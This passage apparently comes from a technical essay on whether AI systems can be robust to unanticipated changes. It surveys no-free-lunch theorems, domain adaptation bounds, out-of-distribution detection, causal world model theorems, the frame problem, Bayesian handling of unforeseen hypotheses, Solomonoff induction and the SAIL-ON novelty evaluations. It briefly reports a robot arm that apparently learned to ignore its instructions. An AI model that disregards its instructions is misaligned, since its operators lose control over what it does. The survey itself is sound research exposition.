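The argument also considers only the number of errors, not how serious they are. Giving way needlessly wastes a few seconds, while failing to give way could injure a cyclist, so a cautious engineer would have the robot give way whenever the rule is in doubt. But the engineer can make that choice only after thinking of Switch.

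### No free lunch

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem*, from the 1990s, extends this kind of reasoning from two worlds to all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a simple example. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Any guessing rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

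The full theorem concerns the accuracy of classifiers on inputs outside the training data. Every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy when all possible ways of labelling those inputs are weighted equally. Researchers often choose between algorithms by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the worst would give the same average accuracy.

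This average is a strange one to care about, though. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the past carries no information about the future, so learning fails. Nearly all of these labellings are patternless, since any compression method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits by more than ten bits. Real data are very different. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a free lunch does exist if simpler problems are more likely, although the algorithms it describes for all structured problems are computable only in the limit.

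Wolpert uses the uniform average over problems as a tool to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its biases match the problems it is given. He doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely. Showing that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to justify an algorithm, since the likely problems might favour a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent, but they accept a weaker one, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

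For unanticipated changes, the two-world argument is the more troubling of the two results because it doesn't depend on averaging over chaotic worlds. Keep and Switch are both orderly, and their rules are about equally simple, so the robot can't tell which world it is in by favoring simplicity.

### What can old labels guarantee in a new place?

Engineers often have labelled examples from an old environment, the *source*, and only unlabelled ones from a new environment, the *target*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after such a move. Let *h* be a classifier that answers yes or no, for instance to whether the robot may drive on. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the engineers collect more unlabelled examples, the bound is:

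ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the target, which the engineers want to know. The term ε_S(*h*) is the error rate in the source, which they can estimate from their labelled data.

The *divergence* *d*(S, T) measures how different the two environments look to the kind of classifier in use. Two classifiers of that kind may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such gap that any pair produces. If two classifiers disagree on 5 per cent of source images and 15 per cent of target images, half the divergence is at least 0.10. Estimating the divergence takes no labels, because whether two classifiers disagree doesn't depend on which one is right. In practice, engineers can train a classifier to tell source images from target images, and the more accurate it is, the larger the divergence.

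Finally, λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that kind can achieve. Call the classifier that achieves it *h\**. It comes into the bound through the proof, which is short:

1. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target at most ½ *d*(S, T) more often than in the source.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most ε_S(*h*) plus the source error of *h\**.

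Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of *h\**. One of these is its error rate in the target, which nobody can measure without knowing some right answers there. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) therefore calls λ non-estimable.

Keep and Switch show how much the bound depends on λ. Suppose the robot follows the old rule perfectly, so its source error is 0. The images are the same before and after the council meets, so the divergence is also 0. Every quantity the engineers can measure is the same in both cases, but λ differs. In Keep, λ is 0, and the bound guarantees perfect performance. In Switch, any classifier that is right about the old rule is wrong about the new one, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

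Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that matter for their method. One example is a spam filter moved to a new user, since people mostly agree about what spam is. A few labels from the target also help. They analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target errors, and show that the divergence and λ matter less as the weight on the target grows. But someone has to notice the change before collecting those labels.

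A popular weaker assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption alone does not guarantee successful learning. A guarantee also requires that the training and target inputs be similar and that some classifier do well on both. They also showed that a common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

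Another approach is to train a network to represent source and target inputs similarly. This reduces the divergence, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that it can also raise λ. If the source has no information about some region of the target, making the two look alike won't supply the missing labels. Even under very strong assumptions, Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, though most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

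### Can a system at least tell that something is new?

A robot that can't determine the right action might still detect that a situation is unfamiliar and call for help. Researchers call this detection problem *out-of-distribution detection*. The system trains on examples from known classes, such as pedestrians and bicycles. In use, it must label new examples of these classes correctly and put everything else into one extra class, "unknown", although its training included no examples of that class.

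In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues work out when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They consider a set of cases, each pairing a distribution of familiar inputs with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* for that set if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as you like to the performance of the best available classifier, at a rate that holds for every case in the set.

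If the set contains every possible case, detection is not learnable for any useful classifier family, because familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. A Onewheel rider may produce the same image as a pedestrian, and then the right label depends on something that isn't in the image. The new give-way rule is an extreme example, because the familiar and unfamiliar images are identical.

Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection still fails under three conditions, which ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs generally meet:

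- the classifiers have limited capacity, in a standard technical sense (finite VC dimension);
- for any given input, some classifier in the family would call it unknown;
- there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier can accept as familiar.

Roughly, a family of models with limited capacity can't draw a tight enough boundary around every possible collection of familiar inputs, so some unfamiliar ones will fall inside. Limited capacity normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough to make detecting unfamiliar inputs learnable.

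One positive result is that, for standard fully connected networks and without overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Images from a digital camera meet this condition, but even a grey image of ten pixels by ten, with 256 shades, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, so a guarantee that holds "given enough examples" is of little practical use to an engineer.

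A more useful result covers the usual case, in which designers have a limited number of familiar datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when a *compatibility* condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single classifier must come close to the best possible performance on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution in the set. This is plausible when unfamiliar inputs look clearly different from familiar ones, as with a photograph of a cow given to a classifier of handwritten digits. It is much less plausible when they look similar, as with a new vehicle that resembles a person standing up. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

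A single rate for all cases is a strict requirement. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax it by letting the amount of data needed differ from case to case, which turns several of the negative results positive. This may explain why detection works reasonably well in practice despite the discouraging theory. But an engineer who doesn't know which case applies can't say beforehand how much data is enough.

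### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A *causal model* is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each effect given its causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it can predict what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable.

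In their setting, an agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the outcome. The decision doesn't affect the environment, so the setting fits a classifier better than a robot, though Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to agents whose decisions do affect it. They also exclude trivial tasks, in which one policy is best in every environment.

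The shifts are *local interventions*. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that depends only on its current value, such as adding two degrees to the temperature. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs with stated probabilities. The agent is told which shift has occurred, and its regret relative to the best policy for that shift must not exceed δ. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the entire causal network behind the utility, except in a vanishingly rare set of finely tuned tasks. If δ is small but positive, they determine an approximation of the network. The error in this approximation grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing.

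The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the robot can take a steep shortcut or the long way round. The shortcut is worth +10 on a dry pavement and −10 on a slippery one, and the long way is always worth 0. An observer wants to know *r*, the probability that the pavement gets slippery if someone makes it rain. The observer tells the robot that it will rain with probability *q*, and that otherwise somebody will keep the rain off and dry the pavement. The shortcut's expected value is then:

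*q*(10 − 20*r*) + (1 − *q*)10 = 10 − 20*qr*

This equals zero, the value of the long way, when *q* = 1/(2*r*). If the robot switches from the shortcut to the long way at *q* = 0.625, then *r* must be 0.8. The observer gets this number from the robot's choices alone, without looking at the pavement. In dry weather the robot would normally take the shortcut, so the second test needs an alternative that favours the long way. The observer says that the weather will stay dry with probability *q*, and that otherwise somebody will make the pavement slippery. If *s* is the probability of a slippery pavement in dry weather, the two routes are equally good when *q* = 1/(2(1 − *s*)). A switch at about *q* = 0.56 means *s* is 0.1, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.1 shows that rain makes the pavement slippery. With enough tests of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the whole network.

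This means that the robot's policies contain the same information as a causal model, not that the robot contains a recognisable diagram of causes or uses one to plan. To extract this information, the observer must already know the utility function and the list of variables.

The theorem also implies a limit on robustness. Suppose the robot's logs show only that lowered barriers and passing trams go together. The logs fit both a world in which trams lower barriers and one in which lowered barriers bring trams. If a repair crew lowers a barrier by hand, the robot should take another route in the first world and wait for a tram in the second. When neither the training data nor any further assumption settles the direction of a causal link, no algorithm can be robust to every such intervention. This is the two-world argument again, with the direction of a causal link in place of the council's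 decision.

### Do the shifts include new kinds of things?

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover ontological shifts, because it assumes a fixed set of variables, a fixed and finite list of values for each, and a fixed utility function. Mixtures of interventions can produce any probability distribution over the variables, but Richens and Everitt say explicitly that changes to the set of variables are not covered. If "type of road user" has the values pedestrian, bicycle, car and animal, no intervention can set it to Onewheel. The theorem also doesn't apply when "delivered to the door" changes its meaning, because that changes the utility function.

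The fixed set, however, consists of the variables in the world, including any the engineers overlooked. Suppose magnetic fields from buried cables have always disturbed the robot's compass, and no engineer thought of this. The fields are still among the variables, and a robot that copes with every change in them must have learned how they work. So the theorem covers some unanticipated changes, namely new behaviour in things that were already there.

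A causal model is necessary for this kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt prove that it is also sufficient, but only for an agent that knows which shift has happened. An agent that doesn't know the shift faces a harder task, so it still needs a causal model, but the model is not always enough. For example, a robot with a perfect causal model of traffic still can't tell Keep from Switch on the first morning.

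### Extensions since 2025

Later work has mostly replaced changes in the environment with changes in the agent's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps, with a failure rate at most δ worse than the best possible. They show that its policy contains a model of how the environment responds to actions. If an action really leads to some result with probability *P*, the error in the model's estimate is at most:

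√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *n* = 51 and δ = 0, the estimate for an outcome with probability 0.5 is within 0.1 of the true value. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat that outcome as impossible, so even a very capable agent may not have learned about rare dangers.

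This theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its behaviour never changes, and that the agent observes it completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement of complete observation and allows agents that act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows both, and requires only that regret be low on average over a family of tests. Nayebi shows that an agent that can't observe everything must keep a memory that separates histories with different likely futures, but need not learn distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

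These extensions are weaker than the 2024 theorem as results about robustness to changes in the world. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know this once somebody interferes with one of them.

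### What each theorem takes as given

| Result | What it assumes about the change |
|---|---|
| Two-world argument | There are two possible worlds, and nothing the agent observes before acting separates them |
| No-free-lunch theorem | The possible inputs and labels are fixed, and every labelling of unseen inputs counts equally |
| Ben-David and colleagues' bound | Unlabelled examples from the new environment are available, and for a useful guarantee some classifier does well in both |
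| Fang and colleagues' positive results | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from a restricted set of distributions |
| Richens and Everitt's theorem | The variables and the utility function stay the same, and the agent knows which intervention has occurred |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem and its extensions | Only the goal or test changes, and the environment goes on behaving as before |

The negative results assume the least. Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorem for all possible cases requires a fixed space of inputs but no list of changes. Every positive guarantee here depends on someone having correctly restricted the possible changes, and the proofs can't be used to check whether the restriction is correct.

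## Can the changes that matter be listed in advance?

A guarantee of robustness holds only if somebody has correctly restricted the changes that can happen, and the most direct way to do that would be to list them all. Early AI researchers, who gave programs their knowledge as sentences of logic, came close to trying this. They soon had trouble stating every condition that must hold for someone to cross a river in a rowing boat.

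In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered what a program must know before it can conclude that a boat will get it across a river. The boat must have unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and it must not be chained to the jetty or full of wasps. Adding enough conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of more. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

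McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. An "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge, even though none is mentioned. If you rule out bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. If you give up and explain the intended solution, the dunce objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

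McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program is told that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from its facts, so if it finds none, it concludes that the boat can cross. If a leak is later added to its facts, it withdraws that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic an added fact never removes a conclusion. McCarthy accepts that outside puzzles the result is only a conjecture.

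Circumscription lets the program conclude that it can use the boat, but it doesn't help with a leak that nobody told it about. The program can act without an endless list of possible problems because it treats any unlisted problem as absent, and an unanticipated change is unlisted by definition.

### What stays the same, and what is relevant

The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the problem of specifying in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program that has rules stating that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. The program paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. It can't deduce that the object is still blue, because its rules don't rule out that moving an object also changes its colour.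 The designers can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 such rules.

One solution to this narrow problem is for the program to assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that the action changed it. Early versions of this rule gave wrong answers even in simple scenarios, but logicians gradually fixed it, and the Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

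Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider problem, which these methods do not solve. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and must update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. How does the robot know to consider the spoon without going through everything it knows? It could consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to notice the bare shelf. To recognise which task it is in, the robot must again pick out relevant features, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress.

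Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on a choice of categories. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then changes every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. People sensibly leave fridgeons out of their ontology, but it is hard to state the principle that excludes them.

Neural networks avoid much of this difficulty because they learn from data what tends to be relevant, rather than storing knowledge as sentences to check one by one. But they learn only what was relevant in training. Fei and colleagues' robot arm, for example, had apparently learned to ignore its instructions.

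### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can solve the problem. They write about *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles an agent's surroundings present, given its goals. For example, a step lets you climb, and a locked door stops you getting in.

One argument starts from the claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object. An engine block helps to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or, because of its corners, a tool for cracking coconuts. The number of uses is indefinite, though perhaps not infinite, because it depends on who has the object and what they are trying to do, and both keep changing. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. Knowing that the block is heavy enough to make a good paperweight doesn't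 help anyone work out that its corners can crack coconuts.

They then claim that an algorithm works within an ontology that somebody defined beforehand. It can combine the elements of that ontology in new ways, as a child can build a huge number of things from Lego bricks. But if the child also has sticky tape and a cutter, they are no longer limited to the bricks' shapes or the ways they clip together, and nobody can list the possible parts. A planning program could work out that an engine block opens coconuts only if its designers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

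Roli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot find a truly new use for anything. For example, an algorithm that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights will never find out that they can also crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues don't think learning helps, because a learner needs the categories "raven" and "black" before it can learn from examples that all ravens are black.

They argue that having a body doesn't help either. A robot might have to open a coconut when the only object within reach is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and register something hard and sharp. But it can't tell that these properties matter to the task and that the block's sliding to the left doesn't. The task may also take several steps, with no measurable progress until the last one, so the robot can't improve gradually. It can succeed only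 by luck or by using knowledge its designers supplied, and in the second case it hasn't discovered anything.

Living things find new uses for objects. Roli and colleagues conclude from this that organisms are not Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and that algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence. If they are right, no amount of training could make a robot robust to changes that require new categories.

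### Does a search need a list?

The claim that nobody can list all of an object's uses is convincing, and it applies to dangers too. Nobody can list every way an engine block might harm a delivery robot, let alone every way a city might. Designers therefore can't list all the changes that matter, but this doesn't show that a machine can't discover the ones they left out.

Suppose the robot's arm accepts ten different commands and can carry out one per second. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty commands. If the robot can physically crack the coconut within twenty seconds, at least one of these sequences does it. A program can generate them all without any concept of a corner or a tool. It only has to recognise an open coconut, which it must do anyway if its goal is to open one. A list of the robot's possible movements therefore includes every use it could make of the block, even though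 the uses themselves can't be listed.

Trying them all would take about sixty trillion years, so Roli and colleagues are right that blind search is hopeless here. But this does not show that success is impossible, and they themselves describe the robot's route to it as "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar complaint about Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith claim that general intelligence is beyond machines because nobody can model the human brain accurately enough. Rapaport replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model, just as people drive cars without one.

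A search can also draw on what the robot already knows. A robot that has seen plates break on stone floors might try hitting the coconut against something hard early in its search. Roli and colleagues would answer that the use then followed from what the robot already knew, so it wasn't new. This makes their claim very hard to test, because any success can be attributed to either luck or prior knowledge. The same objection would apply to a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block, since that person has also met hard edges before.

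### Do learned categories count as predefined?

Roli and colleagues argue that a neural network's categories are predefined, even though its engineers don't write them, because the training set-up implicitly fixes the ontology. The designers choose the variables and the measure of success, and the network can only find correlations between those variables. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, counts all correlations a system extracts from its data as part of its "digital ontology", because those correlations were already in the data.

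This stretches the word "predefined" too far. A camera delivers a fixed grid of pixels, but the grid can show a Onewheel as easily as a bicycle. The format of the input is fixed, but the categories can change as the network learns. If every pattern in the data counts as predefined, then everything a person learns by looking was predefined in the signals from their eyes.

Roli and colleagues also point to programs such as Avida, in which software "organisms" mutate, compete and evolve. Parasites and predators emerge, but the simulations always seem to stall at some level of complexity, and the organisms never exploit a food source that the programmers didn't build in. This is fair evidence about closed worlds, where organisms can discover only what the code defines.

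The kind of blind variation and selection used in Avida can find things outside the code when it is applied to physical hardware. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm that searched for an oscillating circuit by rewiring real transistors, testing each arrangement and varying the best ones. Some of the winning circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of producing their own oscillations. The program had no variable for radio waves, and the researchers hadn't intended to build a receiver.

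Roli and colleagues could fairly point out that Bird and Layzell set the goal. But that objection is about who chooses a machine's goals, and a delivery robot can find an unexpected way round an obstacle even if someone else chose where it delivers the parcel.

### Do organisms escape the limit?

Roli and colleagues argue that organisms have this advantage because they continually produce and repair themselves. An organism has to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it, and this gives it a point of view from which to see new uses for things. In their account, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, which only turns inputs into outputs.

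They cite New Caledonian crows, which solve problems that take several improvised steps, and chimpanzees that learn to use tools. These examples don't show that the process behind such discoveries is beyond computation. A crow has fixed senses and a finite brain, and if a robot's learned categories count as predefined, it isn't clear why a crow's don't. A trained network also doesn't depend only on its current input, since its weights carry the effects of past training.

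Organisms also mistake new things for familiar ones. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles because the bottles look enough like very large females. The beetles have a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't enable them to recognize that the bottles are something new.

In *A third transition in science?*, Kauffman and Roli say they don't think a proof could settle the matter. They hold that mathematics based on set theory can't capture new affordances, so a formal proof would have to use set theory to show that set theory can't be used. This may be consistent, but it means the support for a very strong claim about all possible algorithms depends on how persuasive one finds their examples.

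### Discoveries since 2022, and the replies

Some of those examples are less convincing now. Roli and colleagues used mathematics to illustrate creativity that no algorithm captures, citing Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms in search of a light switch. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The objection that these proofs only combine steps the rules already allowed applies equally to Wiles's proof.

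Robots have improvised with objects too. In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Huang and colleagues used a language model to plan for robots that had only basic movement skills. A four-legged robot used a surfboard to bridge the gap between two sofas, and a robot arm used a hammer to pull a milk carton within reach. The model's training text surely included descriptions of people doing similar things, but these uses were new to the robots, and nobody had written them into the planner.

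Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) reply in *Artificial intelligence* by refining what they mean. They acknowledge that people sometimes find language models' output surprising and creative, and that predicting it has theoretical as well as practical limits. But they hold that real creativity can also be transformative and inventive, and they distinguish what nobody can predict from what nobody can even state beforehand. Nobody can predict the order of a shuffled pack of cards, for example, though anyone can describe all the possible orders.

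*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that algorithms exist in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined. Organisms must first turn a vague situation into a definite problem, and on this view algorithms never face that task. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) discusses newer systems that learn within a conversation, use tools and keep memories. It grants that these features go beyond simple input and output and partly imitate the way living things regulate themselves. But the systems still depend on people for their objectives and hardware, and their feedback loops don't rebuild the conditions they need to keep running.

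That is true of today's systems, but Rubin and colleagues also say that the issue isn't whether computers can model aspects of living organisation. Their argument therefore places much less of a limit on what a machine can find out. If a robot opens a coconut by imitating discovery, it has still opened the coconut. The robot's dependence on people matters more when its designers' measure of success stops making sense, because it has no purpose of its own to guide it. But having its own purpose, as an organism does, wouldn't necessarily lead it to deliver the parcel.

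### Hypotheses nobody thought of

McCarthy rejected the idea that a robot could handle unlisted changes by giving them a small probability. He considered it as a reply to the dunce who solves the river-crossing puzzle by proposing a bridge. A bridge may well be improbable, but people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges or sea monsters occur to them, so they haven't given these things any probability, even a low one.

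Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities, has the same weakness. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and one that is missing never enters the calculation. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* proposes games that would expose this weakness, such as a chess match in which the rook suddenly starts moving like a bishop.

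Suppose a delivery robot skids on the same three corners on a dry morning. Its diagnostic program considers only leftover moisture, with probability 0.6, and worn tyres, with probability 0.4. In fact the council has put a new coating on those corners. Moisture would produce this pattern 2 per cent of the time and worn tyres 0.2 per cent. The program calculates:

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.002) = 0.94

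The program now gives moisture a probability of 94 per cent, though moisture explains the pattern very badly. If the same thing happens the next morning, that probability will rise above 99 per cent. The program gave the first morning's pattern a total probability of only 1.3 per cent, and an engineer can watch for such low totals as a warning sign. But unlikely things do happen, and the warning doesn't identify what is missing.

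In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that reasoners should reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis* that the truth is something else. Suppose the program gives it 5 per cent and reduces the other two hypotheses to 57 and 38 per cent. To update, the program needs a figure for how likely the skidding would be if the cause were something else. If that figure is 50 per cent, the probability of the catch-all rises to 67 per cent, but if it is 1 per cent, the probability falls to 4 per cent. Nobody has good grounds for choosing either figure, because nobody knows what the other cause is.

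In *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for adjusting probabilities after learning of a new possibility. When ordinary evidence eliminates some possibilities, a Bayesian scales up the rest and keeps their ratios. Karni and Vierø reverse this, giving the new possibility a share of the probability and scaling down the old ones in proportion. In this invented example, the robot learns that one-wheeled boards exist and gives them a probability of 0.20.

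| What is crossing the path | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Bicycle | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Animal | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One-wheeled board | not considered | 0.20 |

Pedestrians are still twice as likely as bicycles. Suppose something crosses at 25 kilometres an hour, a speed that the robot expects from 1 per cent of pedestrians, 10 per cent of animals, and 50 per cent of bicycles and boards. Before the change, the robot would have given a 90 per cent probability to a bicycle. Now it gives 52 per cent to a bicycle and 43 per cent to a board, and can prepare for both. But the rule doesn't explain why boards should start at 0.20, or how the robot comes to notice them.

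Keeping the ratios between the old possibilities isn't always right either. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner claimed to be working late. An affair seems more likely than innocent friendship. Then somebody suggests that the two are planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

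A defender of the rule could say that the suggestion is also evidence, and that the rule covers only cases where an agent becomes aware of a new possibility and learns nothing else. The rule would then seldom apply, because agents usually get evidence about a new possibility when they become aware of it. A robot, for example, will usually learn about one-wheeled boards because one has just appeared in front of it.

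Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people can't foresee what they will become aware of, but do learn in which situations they are likely to be surprised. A delivery firm can expect more surprises in its first month in a new city than in its tenth year, and can keep more staff on call without knowing what they will be needed for.

### A prior that contains everything

A more ambitious reply is to start with every hypothesis, so that none is missing. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way to do this. His method takes all the computer programs that could produce the robot's stream of observations and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. The result is a *universal prior*, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability before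 the evidence comes in.

It even includes changes in the rules. "Cyclists give way until 3 May, and robots give way from then on" is a slightly longer program than "cyclists give way", so it starts with a smaller weight, but later evidence can raise it.

Solomonoff also proved that the predictor learns quickly, in a sense. Suppose each observation is a 0 or a 1, and the true probabilities come from a program *K* bits long. Take the gap between the predicted and the true probability at each step, square it, and add up the squares over an unlimited future. The expected total is at most:

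*K* × (ln 2) / 2

For a rule of 1,000 bits, this is about 347. A gap of 0.5 contributes 0.25, so the expected number of gaps that large is at most about 1,400 over all predictions. This guarantee is mathematically remarkable because it covers every computable world at once, but 1,400 bad predictions may be too many for the safety of a cyclist on a shared path. The theorem also gives no information about when they will occur.

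No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next observation and no general method can identify them all. Approximating it also takes a lot of computation. A machine that checked a billion billion programs per second would need about 40,000 years to check every program of exactly 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. Any practical version must leave out nearly all programs, and a person or a learning method has to select which to keep.

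The guarantee also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, which here means that the world follows computable probabilities. Kauffman and Roli deny that this holds for living things. The predictor can do without the assumption to some extent, because its predictions are never much worse in total than those of the best computable model, even if no model is exactly true. But if every computable model predicts badly, this does not ensure that the predictor will do well.

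A robot's own presence causes a further problem. Solomonoff's predictor considers only computable hypotheses but isn't computable itself, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world that contains it. A practical approximation is computable, but the robot doesn't have enough computing power to fully simulate the street, because the simulation would have to include the robot's own computer as well as everything else.

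The weights also depend on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, so a contrived language can make a strange hypothesis short and a sensible one long. In a language with a built-in word for fridgeons, a theory about Fodor's fridge might be shorter than one about ice.

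## Can purpose-built agents detect and adapt to changes hidden from their designers?

A practical machine can't start with every hypothesis, but it can start with one model of its surroundings and repair that model when its predictions are wrong. Several teams built such agents for SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme on open-world novelty. The programme also dealt with a weakness of many robustness experiments. The people who build a system often choose the changes they test it on, and Holder and colleagues point out that such changes aren't truly unanticipated.

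SAIL-ON therefore had ten teams build agents and six other teams run the tests, with a "firewall" between them so that the builders wouldn't know which changes were coming. By the end, each agent had to work in three settings plus a military one, which made it harder to tailor an agent to a single game.

If an agent does well under these rules, its builders can't have prepared it for that particular change. As with the robot benchmarks, though, somebody still had to think of every change. Hiding the changes also makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify results.

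### One trial and its scores

Before a trial, the adaptive agent learns the normal version of a game. The evaluators train a *baseline* agent on the same material, using a state-of-the-art system that has no special components for handling novelty. Both agents then play a series of normal games. At some point the evaluators change the game without telling either agent, and the change lasts until the trial ends. Typically both agents start to do worse. The baseline's performance stays at the lower level, while the adaptive agent should signal that the game has changed, work out how, and recover. The evaluators run many trials, introducing the change at a different point in each.

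A trial counts as *correctly detected* only if the agent raises its first alarm after the change. An agent could improve this score by waiting longer to raise the alarm, so the evaluators also count the games between the change and the alarm. They report the share of trials with a false alarm separately.

Two ratios measure recovery:

reaction ratio = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

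improvement share = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of its games before the change and 30 per cent afterwards, while the adaptive agent wins 60 per cent afterwards. The reaction ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, and the improvement share is 60/90, or 0.67. An improvement share of 0.5 would mean that the two agents won equally often after the change.

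The evaluators also calculate the improvement share for the first and last tenths of the games after the change. If the agent wins 20 per cent of the first tenth, because it is experimenting, and 76 per cent of the last, its share rises from 0.40 to 0.72.

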